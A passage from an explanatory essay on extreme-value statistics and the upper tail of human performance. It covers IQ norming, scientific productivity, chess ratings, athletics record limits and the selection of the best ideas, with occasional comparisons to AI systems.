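Suppose that scores follow the normal curve in the example up to 3.7, which covers 999 people in a thousand, and the Pareto tail above that. The best of eight billion people would still score about 105, the same as with a fully Pareto upper half. A thousand scores that fit the normal curve perfectly would therefore be compatible with a best score of either 6.5 or 105.

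One objection to this hybrid is that the density of people drops abruptly by about two-thirds just above the join at 3.7, which few natural processes would produce. Some models rule out such jumps. If the density has to be continuous, the height of the normal curve at the join determines α, and the only remaining choice is where to put the join.

| Position of the join | Resulting α | Score exceeded by 1 in 8 billion |
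|---|---|---|
| 2 SD above the mean | 7.5 | 35 |
| 3 SD | 13.6 | 12 |
| 4 SD | 21.7 | 8 |

If the curves join continuously at 2, 3 or 4 SD, the best person's score cannot be 105, but it still changes more than fourfold. Joining them at 2 SD raises the 99.9th percentile from 3.7 to about 4.2, a difference that a large sample might detect. Joining them at 3 or 4 SD leaves that percentile almost unchanged.

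Another weakness of the continuous version is that its α comes from the shape of the normal curve at the join, and so from data on people who are good but not exceptional. Belzile and Davison warn that in such hybrids the model for ordinary values can have too much influence on the estimated tail. A forecaster who uses one should vary the join and report how much the estimated maximum changes.

### Ceilings

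The source of a ceiling on human performance affects comparisons with AI. A machine may exceed a limit set by human bodies or brains, but not one built into the task, such as full marks on a test.

In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) analysed 25,244 times by 5,618 male athletes from 1991 to 2023. After converting times to speeds, they estimated ξ at about −0.20, which implies a maximum speed for human sprinters, though not for machines such as motorcycles. Their best estimate of the fastest possible time under present conditions is 9.56 seconds, only 0.02 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's record, with a 95 per cent bound of 9.49. For women the estimate is 10.34 seconds, against a record of 10.49. With ξ at −0.20, ten times as many male sprinters would be expected to close only about 37 per cent of the gap in speed between the best of them and the limit.

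Even when human performance has a limit, the record holder may not be near it. *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) estimates ξ at −0.147 for elite swimming and finds that in most events the fastest possible time is 93 to 95 per cent of the world record.

A negative ξ does not prove that there is a ceiling, either. A normal curve has no ceiling, but Belzile and Davison note that its tail approaches the exponential shape so slowly that the fitted ξ is negative in practice. For example, matching a generalized Pareto distribution to the average and spread of the top 5 per cent of a normal curve gives a ξ of about −0.13, close to the swimmers' figure. The fit implies a ceiling at 5.2 SD, although the normal curve puts roughly 700 people in eight billion above that level.

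Ceilings built into tasks are easier to establish because the rules define them. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, and many adults can play perfectly. A far more intelligent system could win more often against careless opponents, but it could never beat a careful one. The best person is at the limit, so the game can't measure how much better the system is at anything else.

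Tests with a maximum score have the same problem in a milder form. If a test has 100 equally hard questions and the best person's odds of answering each one correctly are 49 to 1, that person should score about 98. A system with odds ten times better should score about 99.8, less than two points more, and the two might well tie on a single sitting. To separate them, the examiner would need harder questions or another measure, such as the time they take. Counting errors instead of correct answers also makes the difference easier to see, because the person should make about ten times as many errors as the system.

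AI systems that make several attempts at a question can also run into a ceiling, since their error can't fall below zero. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simple model in which a system makes k guesses at a number and an ideal judge picks the closest. The distance of the closest guess from the truth shrinks roughly as 1/k, so the average squared error falls as 1/k². Each doubling of the number of guesses cuts the squared error to about a quarter, so each removes a smaller amount than the one before.

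## What records of human performance show about the top

Evidence about the upper tail of human performance has to come from what exceptional people have done. Publishers test large samples for IQ, but the scores closely follow a normal curve because of how publishers calculate them, so the fit isn't evidence of how ability is distributed at the top.

### How IQ scores become normal

To set an IQ scale, a publisher ranks the raw results of its reference sample (or norming sample) within each age group. It then gives each rank the IQ it would have on a normal curve. Anyone who does better than 97.7 per cent of their age group gets at least 130, whatever their raw result was.

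Suppose a test consists of solving as many puzzles as possible in an hour, and the median person solves 20. If the top 2.3 per cent solve at least 30, someone who solves 30 gets an IQ of 130. If they solve at least 200, someone has to solve 200 to get the same score. The raw results have a far heavier tail in the second case, but the two sets of IQs are identical.

In the early twentieth century, psychologists calculated the first IQs by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. This method didn't force the scores onto a normal curve, but their spread depended on which questions the test's designers had assigned to each age.

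Norming samples also include few people at the top. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (2008), a widely used IQ test, was normed on 2,200 people in 13 age groups, none larger than 200. On a normal curve, the highest scorer among 200 people should be about 2.75 SD above the mean, at an IQ of 141. The whole sample should include about three people above 145. The chance that it included anyone above 160, the top of the test's scale, was about 7 per cent. Publishers estimate the top of the scale by smoothing and extrapolating.

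Raw marks avoid the forced curve, but their distribution depends on the questions as well as the people. According to AI Impacts, in one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates with a maximum of 120 marks, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A normal curve would not have a third of its values at the minimum. But an easier exam would have separated the weaker entrants and bunched the strongest near full marks.

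### Papers and citations

Counts of finished work don't depend on an examiner's choice of questions. Alfred Lotka published one of the first such counts in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926). He used the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916 to count the papers of 6,891 chemists whose surnames began with A or B. He also counted the contributions of 1,325 physicists in a set of historical tables. In both groups, about 60 per cent of people had a single entry, and the number with n entries was roughly 1/n² of the number with one. So about a quarter as many people had two entries as had one, and about a ninth as many had three.

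Under Lotka's rule, the share of people with at least n entries is roughly 0.6/n, which is a Pareto tail with α = 1 and has an infinite mean. The rule fits the great majority of chemists well but greatly overestimates the output of the most prolific. It implies that the top chemist among 6,891 would have written around 4,000 papers in ten years, more than one a day.

The physicist William Shockley studied individual laboratories in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). AI Impacts reports his finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Shockley found that publication rates were roughly lognormal. He suggested that this was because output depends on the product of about eight separate abilities, such as finding a good problem, working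 on it effectively, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, and writing it up. Someone 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight would produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

Output that is the product of many independent factors tends to be lognormal, because its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a normal curve. Suppose the eight abilities are lognormal and independent, and that a person 1 SD above average in one (on the logarithmic scale) is 50 per cent better at it than is typical. Only about one person in 2.5 million would be at least that good at all eight. But one in 430 would produce at least 26 times the typical output, because great strength in a few abilities can make up for ordinary levels of the rest.

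Shockley inferred this mechanism from publication counts and did not measure the eight abilities separately. The approximation is also least reliable in the far tail, because with only eight factors, the output of the very best people still depends on how each factor is distributed.

A researcher's output also varies from paper to paper. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), followed the careers of 2,887 physicists and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their publications. Big successes cluster in certain parts of a career mainly because scientists publish more papers then.

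Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as the product of two roughly lognormal numbers. One, called Q, is specific to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career. The other is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution shared by all scientists. A scientist's best paper therefore depends on Q, luck, and the number of papers they write. The model combines Northtown, where people differ but each is consistent, with Southtown, where only luck varies.

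The mixture of ability and luck affects who produces the best work. Suppose that the logarithm of Q has an SD of 0.5 and the logarithm of luck has an SD of 1. About one paper in 5,800 would then get at least 55 times the typical number of citations. If a paper got exactly 55 times the typical number, its author would on average be 1.6 SD above the mean in log Q, as high as about one scientist in 18. An estimate of the best paper based only on the best scientist's ability would leave out luck, which contributed most to the paper's success.

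Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, though. Scientists tend to read and cite papers that others have already cited, which gives citations a heavier tail than quality. The model is also based on people with long careers, so it leaves out those who published little and gave up.

### Heavy tails or a way of counting

O'Boyle and Aguinis extended the argument beyond science in *The Best and the Rest* (2012). They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For researchers, they counted articles in the top five journals of each field over about nine years. For the other groups, they used measures such as award nominations, election wins and sporting statistics. In 94 per cent of the samples, a Pareto distribution fitted better than a normal one. They concluded that a small elite produces much of the output in many occupations and that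 psychologists are wrong to assume performance is normally distributed.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that much of the skew came from the measures. Most people in an occupation never publish in a leading journal or win a major award, so counting only those who do leaves out the lower part of the distribution. People also have unequal opportunities, as when a coach gives the best players more time on the field. Beck and colleagues argued that performance should look closer to normal when researchers study people with similar jobs and opportunities, include the whole range of performers, and combine many kinds of behaviour. They found that it was closer to normal in data that met these conditions more fully.

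Counting rare events can create skew even among equally able people. Suppose 1,000 researchers of equal ability each publish an average of half an article per decade in the top journals. By chance alone, about 607 of them will publish none in a decade, 303 one, 76 two and 14 three or more. A study that finds its researchers through those journals will omit the 607. Of the remaining 393, 77 per cent will have one article and a few will have three or four, so most will look ordinary and a few will look exceptional.

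But chance of this kind doesn't produce a long tail. With the same average, fewer than one researcher in a billion would publish ten such articles in a decade, yet some do. Researchers' underlying rates must therefore differ, whether because of ability, money, colleagues or time for research. Beck and colleagues' criticism thus weakens the evidence from the many people with one or two articles more than the evidence from the few with ten.

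Supervisors' ratings can understate differences among the best performers. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who produces ten times as much as a good colleague may get a 5 when the colleague gets a 4. Ratings of behaviour can therefore follow a normal curve even when the value of what people produce does not.

The original comparison also tested only two distributions, the normal and the Pareto. A sample can fit a Pareto curve better than a normal one and still fit a lognormal or exponential curve better than either. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared more distributions, using 229 samples of output from occupations that included film directors, athletes, bank tellers and grocery checkers. In about 75 per cent of the samples, the best description was an exponential tail, a category that included power laws with an exponential cutoff.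 These tails are thinner at the far end than a pure Pareto tail. Aguinis worked on both studies, and the second supports the Pareto tail much less than the first.

### Predicting the best players from the size of the group

If a large group and a small group share the same distribution, extreme-value estimates also predict how far the best of the large group should be ahead of the best of the small one, as in the comparison of Dutch and Norwegian heights. Researchers can test this prediction without first identifying the tail.

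Charness and Gerchak applied this idea to chess in 1996. *Gender differences in SCRABBLE performance and associated engagement in purposeful practice activities* describes their proposal that the far larger number of male players could account for men's dominance at the top, without any difference in underlying ability. It gives an example with 100 million men and 50,000 women drawn from the same distribution. If that distribution is normal, the ten best men will average about 5.4 SD above the mean and the ten best women about 3.8.

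In *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?*, Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues (2009) tested the idea on the German Chess Federation's rating list for April 2007. The list had 113,386 men and 7,013 women. Women made up 5.82 per cent of the players, according to ChessBase's *Explaining male predominance in chess*. Bilalić and colleagues used the mean (1461 points) and SD (342 points) of all the ratings to calculate how far apart the best men and women should be if both groups followed the same normal curve. They compared the best man with the best woman, the second-best man with the second-best woman, and so on for 100 pairs.

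Their approximation for the k-th best of n players, reproduced in *Expected $k$ highest value from $n$ Gaussian draws* (2023), is:

μ + 1.25σ + 0.287σ · [n! / ((n − k)! · n^k)] · (ln n − H(k − 1))

Here μ is the mean, σ is the SD, and H(k − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1), with H(0) = 0. For the single best player, k is 1 and the term in square brackets equals 1, so the expected rating is μ + 1.25σ + 0.287σ ln n. The gap between the best man and the best woman is 0.287σ times the logarithm of the ratio of men to women. With 16 men for every woman and an SD of 342, the gap is 273 points.

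Over the 100 pairs, the formula gave an average gap of 341 points, and the actual average was 353. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the difference in group size accounted for 96 per cent of the gap and left little for biology or culture to explain.

Knapp objected in *Are Participation Rates Sufficient to Explain Gender Differences in Chess Performance?* (2010), a comment in the same journal. He disputed the method and concluded that the difference in numbers explained considerably less of the gap. One weakness in the method is easy to check. *Expected $k$ highest value from $n$ Gaussian draws* simulated 10,000 players with a mean of 1800 and an SD of 300, and found that Blom's formula was more accurate than Bilalić and colleagues' for large k. Applying both formulas to the German figures gives these expected gaps, in rating points:

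| Pair | Bilalić and colleagues' formula | Blom's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Best man and best woman | 273 | 222 |
| 10th best | 277 | 262 |
| 50th best | 335 | 299 |
| 100th best | 429 | 320 |
| Average of all 100 pairs | 341 | 294 |

With the more accurate formula, numbers alone still account for 83 per cent of the actual gap, but the unexplained part grows from 12 points to 59.

The normal curve also fits badly at the top. If ratings followed a normal curve with a mean of 1461 and an SD of 342, the best of 113,386 men should have a rating of about 2970. That would put Germany's best player more than 100 points above the world's strongest player, whose rating is 2837. Real ratings must therefore thin out faster at the top than this curve does. A thinner tail would also shrink the gap that the number of players alone can explain, because top players would be closer together.

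The calculation also assumes equal distributions for male and female players. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* analysed a German database with 123,358 male and 7,789 female players. At age ten, boys were rated around 700 and girls around 650, but both had reached 1300 by about age 20. These averages are close, but they don't show whether the spreads are equal, and a small difference in spread has a large effect at the top. The calculation also takes the number of players as given. If discouragement makes talented girls more likely to give up, it affects the quality of the female players as well as their number.

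The German data thus give moderately good support to the idea that larger groups have better top players, but the same curve missed the best player's actual rating by hundreds of points. Errors in the assumed mean cancel out when one group's estimate is subtracted from another's, but they remain in an estimate of how good the best person is.

### Limits that athletes have since passed

Athletics has thousands of results near the top, all measured in seconds or metres, and new records test predicted limits. In *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006, published in a journal in 2008), Einmahl and Magnus estimated the best possible performance in 14 events for men and 14 for women. Most earlier attempts had extrapolated the history of world records. Einmahl and Magnus instead used one personal best from each of many top athletes to estimate where the distribution ends. They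 defined the limit as what is possible with current knowledge, equipment and drug rules.

A press release from Tilburg University, where both worked, gives some of the results. They estimated from the personal bests of 1,546 men that the marathon record could fall by no more than 49 seconds, from the 2:04:55 that Paul Tergat set in 2003 to 2:04:06. Haile Gebrselassie took 29 seconds off Tergat's time in September 2007 (Martin, *A class of his own*, 2008). A year later he ran 2:03:59, beating the estimated limit (World Athletics, *FLASH!*, 2008).

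The estimated limit now looks far too slow. According to World Athletics' *Sawe breaks two-hour barrier with 1:59:30 world record at London Marathon* (2026), Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in April 2026, 4 minutes 36 seconds faster than that limit. The estimate allowed for a speed 0.7 per cent faster than Tergat's record, and Sawe ran 4.5 per cent faster than that record.

Other events turned out differently. The table compares the limits with later records, using figures from the Associated Press's *A look at some notable milestones achieved in world athletics* (2026), The Sports Examiner, and Gruisen's *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (2017), a student thesis that repeated the analysis with newer data.

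| Event | Record at the time | Estimated limit | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's marathon | 2:04:55 | 2:04:06 | 1:59:30 |
| Men's 100 m | 9.77 s | 9.29 s | 9.58 s |
| Women's 100 m | 10.49 s | 10.11 s | 10.49 s (unchanged) |
| Men's discus | 74.08 m | About 77 m | 75.56 m |
| Women's javelin | 71.70 m | About 71.70 m | 72.28 m |

The press release described both javelin records as apparently unbeatable. The women's record later rose by 58 centimetres, while the men's record of 98.48 metres still stood when Gruisen collected his data in 2017.

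Einmahl and Magnus could fairly reply that their limits applied only to the conditions of the time. Marathon runners now have far better shoes, for example. Sawe's race seems to reflect a change in conditions more than one exceptional man, since three runners in it beat the previous record of 2:00:35. But limits that apply only to the conditions of the time are less useful for forecasting. Gruisen's update, which included 2,223 male marathon runners and a record of 2:02:57, estimated that the record could improve by about three more minutes. That implies a limit of roughly 1:59:57, which the first two finishers in London both beat nine years later.

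More data can move an estimated limit even when conditions stay much the same. *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory* (2009) raised the estimate for the men's 100 metres from 9.29 seconds to 9.51, and Einmahl and He published an estimate of 9.56 in 2025. The estimated limit rose by 0.27 seconds in total, while the record fell by 0.19.

The estimated limit also depends on the method. In *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics*, Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana (2011) analysed six men's indoor events and found evidence of a ceiling in all of them. Two estimators gave limits of 8.84 and 9.12 metres for the long jump, where the best jump in the data was 8.79 metres, and 6.16 and 6.22 metres for the pole vault. The Sports Examiner's figures imply that Armand Duplantis has since raised the pole vault world record, which can be set indoors or outdoors, to about 6.31 metres.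 Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues also found in simulations that estimators of the limit behaved erratically, and they called for better ones.

Less formal predictions have been either too cautious or too optimistic. According to the American magazine *Outside*, the British runner Ron Hill considered 2:05 a realistic limit for the marathon in 1981, and a 1976 article in *Scientific American* predicted a 3:30 mile by 2028, which *Outside* calls hopelessly optimistic.

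Einmahl and He's newer data also help to separate differences between athletes from variation within each athlete's results. They include up to five annual bests per athlete, where the 2006 study used one personal best. If a man had one time among the fastest 1,000 of about 25,000, his other times were also in the fastest 1,000 in 63 per cent of cases, compared with about 4 per cent if athletes were interchangeable. For women the figure was 64 per cent. Sprinting is much closer to Northtown than to Southtown, at least when each try is an athlete's best time in a year. Allowing for differences between athletes reduced the variance of the estimated limits by about 35 per cent.

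As the marathon shows, the best possible human performance depends on the tools people have. This matters for comparisons with AI because a limit estimated from mathematicians working with pen and paper would not apply to mathematicians with computers.

### How wide the human range is

The gap between the best person and the average also varies greatly between tasks. AI Impacts gathered evidence on this in response to the view, defended by Yudkowsky, that everyone from the least able person to Einstein occupies a narrow band on the scale of possible intelligence.

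According to the page, programmers reportedly differ in productivity by a factor of ten, although researchers dispute this, and some pupils have to work ten times harder than others to pass the same classes. By comparison, people's heights commonly differ by a factor of about 1.5, and about four at the extremes. The figures for scientists and programmers compare people already in the field, most of whom are probably above average for the whole population, so the full range is likely to be wider.

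A tenfold difference in output within a laboratory does not determine how much the best person in the world could produce. If output is lognormal and the top 1 per cent of researchers produce at least ten times as much as the bottom 1 per cent, the natural logarithm of output has an SD of about 0.5. The level of output that one person in eight billion exceeds would then be about 23 times the median. A distribution with a heavier tail could have the same tenfold ratio and a much higher maximum.

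Where scores have no true zero, AI Impacts uses a different measure of width, which is how long AI took to cross the human range:

- In chess, programs took about forty years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion.
- In Go, programs took about 25 years to cover most of the range from beginner to top professional.
- In draughts, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and another beat the second-highest-rated player in history in 1994.
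- In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a program went from the lower end of champion level to beating the best champions in two or three years. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

These times depend on how much people differ, but also on how fast computers improved and how many people worked on each problem. Three of the four examples are board games, and the latest ended in 2011. These examples are weak evidence about how quickly a modern system would cross the human range in research or writing.

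AI Impacts also warns against inferring too much from the width of the range of human ability. Every generation inherits new harmful mutations, some of which affect the brain, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to improve on the best brains. AI Impacts compares these mutations to breaking a random part of a machine, which usually makes the machine worse but doesn't show that it was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. A wide gap between average and outstanding people therefore doesn't show how much better than the best person an AI could be.

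### Which tail fits which kind of output

No single curve fits all these records. For each kind of output, the table shows which tail the records support and the main weakness of that evidence.

| Output | Best-supported tail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IQ scores | None, because the normal curve is built in | Age groups of 200 people end at about 2.75 SD |
| Papers per scientist | Lognormal, or Pareto with a cutoff | Counts ignore quality and omit people with no papers |
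| Citations per paper | Lognormal | Well-known papers attract further citations |
| Counts of output in many occupations | Mostly exponential | People have unequal opportunities |
| Ratings of job performance | Roughly normal in the middle | Rating scales compress differences at the top |
| Chess ratings | Thinner than normal | The data come from one country |
| Race times, throws and jumps | A ceiling under fixed conditions | New equipment and methods move the ceiling |

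How far ahead the best performers look also depends on the scale. In chess, a rating increase of 342 points, one standard deviation of German ratings, multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about seven. If ratings were normally distributed, the odds of beating an average player would be lognormally distributed, and the best players would look much further ahead in odds than in ratings.

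For research, which matters most in forecasts about AI, counts of both papers and citations fit a lognormal tail better than a normal one. A Pareto tail is a reasonable alternative within the range of scientists' records, but it can fail badly beyond that range, as it does for Lotka's chemists. Each set of records covers only thousands of scientists, so even the lognormal curve has to be extrapolated to estimate the best of eight billion people.

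## The best of many human ideas

The formulas for the best of many people also work for ideas, with each draw standing for one idea instead of one person. Unlike the number of people alive, the number of product ideas collected is up to the company, and one employee may supply dozens. Ideas also bring problems that race times don't, because it is hard to tell which idea is best and two people may have the same one.

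### How many concepts to test

Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, treat early product development as a search for the most profitable design. The profit from each design is a random draw and each test costs money, so developers must weigh the cost of testing another design against the chance that it beats all the others.

The best number of tests is easiest to derive if profits follow a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale σ. The best of n designs then has an expected profit of μ + σ(ln n + 0.577), so one more test raises it by about σ/n. Testing is worthwhile until that gain falls to the cost of a test, c, so the best number of tests is σ/c.

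An appendix by Girotra and colleagues covers the other limit forms too. For a tail index ξ below 1, the best of n draws averages μ + (σ/ξ) · (n^ξ · Γ(1 − ξ) − 1), where Γ is the gamma function. Setting the gain from one more test equal to c gives the best number of tests:

n = [σ · Γ(1 − ξ) / c]^(1/(1 − ξ))

Suppose the profits from a company's designs have a standard deviation of $1 million. The table shows how many designs the company should test, and the total cost, for three possible tails of the profit distribution.

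| Tail of profits | Tests at $10,000 each | Tests at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (ξ = −0.2) | 41 ($0.41 million) | 74 ($0.37 million) |
| Gumbel (ξ = 0) | 78 ($0.78 million) | 156 ($0.78 million) |
| Pareto-like (ξ = 0.2) | 180 ($1.80 million) | 428 ($2.14 million) |

With the Gumbel tail, halving the price of a test doubles the number of tests the company should run, so the budget stays the same. With the Pareto-like tail, cheaper tests justify a larger budget, because there is always a fair chance of finding something far better. With a ceiling, the company should spend less in total when tests get cheaper.

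At $10,000 a test, the best number of tests ranges from 41 to 180, although the SD is the same in every row. A company therefore needs to know the shape of the distribution's tail, which is hard to estimate. Girotra and colleagues report that this family of distributions fits data from real organisations reasonably well. They think it suits ideas because people discard some of their worst ideas before sharing them. But all three rows of the table belong to this family, so a good fit to the family doesn't identify the best number of tests.

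The calculation also assumes that a test reveals a design's profit exactly and that no two designs are the same.

### Teams and people who start alone

Girotra and colleagues tested how a group's way of working affects the quality of its best ideas. Many companies have people brainstorm together. Earlier experiments had found that people produce more ideas when they work separately, but they mostly measured the number of ideas and their average quality. Girotra and colleagues also measured how much the ideas varied in quality, how well the group judged them, and how good the best ones were.

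Working in a team can be expected to reduce the number of ideas, because only one person can speak at a time, some people leave the work to others, and some keep quiet for fear of criticism. Teams also tend towards agreement, which should make their ideas more alike and reduce the variance. People who watched an idea develop may also judge it by its history as well as its merits.

The participants were 44 students on a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania, all trained in generating ideas. They worked in groups of four under two arrangements:

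- In the team arrangement, the four worked together for 30 minutes.
- In the hybrid arrangement, each person worked alone for 10 minutes and ranked their own ideas. The four then spent 20 minutes sharing these and thinking of more.

Under both arrangements, the group then had five minutes to agree on its five best ideas. Every student took part in both, and the researchers varied the order. One task was to invent sports products for students, and the other to invent products for student rooms.

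The students produced 443 ideas, including a bin that reduces odours and a folding table that attaches to a toilet. A panel of 41 MBA students rated the ideas' business value from 1 to 10, with at least 20 ratings for each idea. Another 88 students rated how likely they would be to buy each product, with at least 44 ratings for each.

| Result | Hybrid groups | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
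| Average business value | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average purchase intent | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Variance in business value | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| Variance in purchase intent | 8.23 | 8.06 |
| Business value of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Purchase intent for the five best ideas | 6.20 | 5.30 |

Hybrid groups produced 2.4 times as many ideas, and those ideas were better on average. The differences in variance were small enough to be due to chance. Their lead in business value was 0.27 points for the average idea but 0.85 points for the five best, so comparing only the averages would have missed most of the benefit.

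Extreme-value theory explains most of this larger lead. On a normal curve, the five best of 28 ideas should average about 1.4 SD above the mean, and the five best of 12 about 0.9 SD. The hybrid groups' five best ideas were 1.24 points above their mean, which implies an SD of 0.88 points. The teams' five best were 0.66 points above their mean, which implies an SD of 0.75. These SDs are similar, so the hybrid groups' lead is close to what would be expected from their higher average and larger number of ideas.

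The experiment also tested a common argument for brainstorming, that people improve on one another's ideas. Three judges classified every idea by features such as the type of product and its main benefit, and counted how many of three features it shared with the previous idea. Team ideas shared 2.41 features on average, and hybrid ideas shared 2.20. But the extra similarity did not produce more or better ideas, and in one of the researchers' models it lowered average quality.

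These were half-hour sessions with students, and the variance result in particular may not carry over to other work. Girotra and colleagues cite a study of patents that found inventors working alone had more variable results than those who collaborated, and a study of comic books that found the opposite.

### The cost of choosing badly

The hybrid groups produced clearly better ideas, but a group must also recognize its good ideas to benefit from them. Girotra and colleagues compared the groups' own rankings with the judges' ratings. The hybrid groups' rank correlations were 0.16 for business value and 0.18 for purchase intent, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The teams' correlations were 0.08 and 0.10, too weak to distinguish from zero.

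A short derivation shows how much true quality is lost when judged quality is only weakly correlated with it. Suppose that true quality, Q, and judged quality, J, are jointly normal with a correlation of r, and that each has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.

1. True quality can then be written as Q = rJ + √(1 − r²) · e, where e is everything about the idea's quality that the judgement misses. It has a mean of 0 and is independent of J.
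2. The group picks the idea with the highest J. The expected value of that J is the expected maximum of N draws, m(N).
3. Picking by J favours neither high nor low values of e, so e still averages 0 for the chosen idea.
4. The expected true quality of the chosen idea is therefore r · m(N).

The best of 1,000 ideas is expected to be 3.24 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. If the correlation r between judged and actual quality is 0.9, the idea judged best averages 2.92 SD above the mean, which matches the true best of about 350 ideas. If r is 0.3, it averages only 0.97 SD above the mean, which is less than the true best of four, and it has about a one in six chance of being worse than the average idea.

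| Correlation (r) | Ideas | True quality of the chosen idea (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 1 million | 1.46 |
| 0.45 | 1,000 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.24 |

If one judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, collecting a thousand times as many ideas helps no more than raising that correlation to 0.45. Raising the correlation can take much less effort. If different judges make independent errors, the average rating of three such judges has a correlation of 0.48 with true quality, and the average of 43 reaches 0.9. Averaging helps less when judges share a bias, because it doesn't remove errors they have in common.

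Testing a shortlist also helps. Suppose a company with 1,000 ideas and r = 0.3 accurately tests the ten that look best. The best of those ten would average about 2.3 SD above the mean, compared with 0.97 SD for the idea that looked best. Girotra and colleagues give uncertainty about quality as one reason organisations usually invest in a few ideas instead of one.

By the same formula, a group's five chosen ideas should capture a share r of the gap between the average idea and the true five best. The ideas that teams selected had an average business value of 4.77, 0.25 points above the team average. The true five best were 0.66 points above it, so r was about 0.38. For purchase intent, the selected ideas averaged 4.63, which implies an r of only 0.07. These estimates are rough, but even the higher one means that teams missed more than half of the gain from perfect selection.

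The hybrid groups' selected ideas averaged 4.63 for business value, slightly below the teams' 4.77, and 4.95 for purchase intent. Girotra and colleagues conclude that noisy selection greatly reduced the hybrid groups' advantage. However, the selected ideas from hybrid groups and teams received 5,720 of the 8,950 business ratings, whereas five ideas per group would have received only about 2,200. The hybrid figures therefore seem to include ideas that people had ranked while working alone, which would pull the average towards the overall mean and make the hybrid groups' final choices look worse than they were.

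Selection noise also affects the panel's five best ideas. The panel probably overrated some of them by chance, so their scores somewhat overstate their true quality.

### Duplicate ideas

When many people work separately, some of them have the same idea. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, measured how often this happens in five collections totaling 1,368 ideas. Students in product development and innovation courses produced the ideas independently, usually five each. Three collections covered new businesses, web-based products and classroom technologies, and the other two covered physical products for students.

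Kornish and Ulrich asked 230 raters to read lists of roughly 80 ideas each and group those that were similar or essentially identical, because comparing every pair of ideas would have taken about 200,000 comparisons. Under their stricter rule, two ideas counted as identical if at least 70 per cent of the raters who saw both said so. By that rule, 87 per cent of the ideas for classroom technologies were unique, as were 93 to 96 per cent of those in the other collections. When only half the raters had to agree, 69 to 87 per cent of the ideas in each collection were unique.

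They used the duplicates to estimate how many different ideas such students could ever produce. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch fish, release them, and see how often the same ones turn up again. If there are T possible ideas and each is equally likely, the expected number of different ideas among N is

u = T · (1 − e^(−N/T))

The 311 ideas for classroom technologies included 271 different ones, which gives a T of about 1,100, with a 95 per cent range of 806 to 1,493. The estimates for the four broader subjects ranged from about 2,100 to about 2,700.

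In the next table, T is 1,103, the estimate for classroom technologies. The table assumes that quality is normally distributed among the different ideas and that duplicates of an idea are equally good.

| Ideas collected | Different ideas | Best idea if all were different (SD) | Best idea with duplicates (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 166 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 658 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,103 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
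| 1 million | 1,103 | 4.9 | 3.3 |

Kornish and Ulrich point out that Dahan and Mendelson treat every concept as unique, so their model gives an upper limit on how many ideas to generate. Duplicates barely matter to a company that tests 180 concepts, but with a million ideas the effective number of tries is only 1,103, and almost all the extra effort produces repeats.

The limit on the number of ideas applies to a particular group and a particular question. Kornish and Ulrich note that schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would think of different ideas for surgical instruments. Adding people with different knowledge can therefore help even when adding more people with the same knowledge no longer does. The number of ideas is finite only because the raters ignored small differences, since any idea can be varied in endless detail.

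The assumption that all ideas are equally likely is another weakness. Kornish and Ulrich repeated the estimates using the frequencies with which ideas appeared, and the totals rose by 4 to 10 per cent. But those frequencies come from a few hundred ideas, so they provide little information about ideas that occur to one person in 100,000. If many such ideas exist, a very large crowd would keep finding new ones.

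Kornish and Ulrich found no sign that rare ideas were better than common ones, which might have justified searching for them. In five of ten statistical tests, ideas from larger clusters of similar ideas received significantly higher ratings, and in none did they receive significantly lower ones. Several people may propose the same product because many people need it. But the ratings came from fellow students, who may have undervalued unfamiliar ideas.

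### Economic growth and the tail of ideas

Economists who study long-run growth face the same question on a much larger scale. If technology improves when researchers find a better idea than the best one so far, then how much a growing number of researchers can achieve depends on the upper tail of the distribution of idea quality.

Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) models research as repeated draws of new ways to make each product. A firm uses a new method only if it is more productive than the best existing one. Kortum wanted to explain why the number of researchers had risen sharply for decades while patenting and productivity growth had not.

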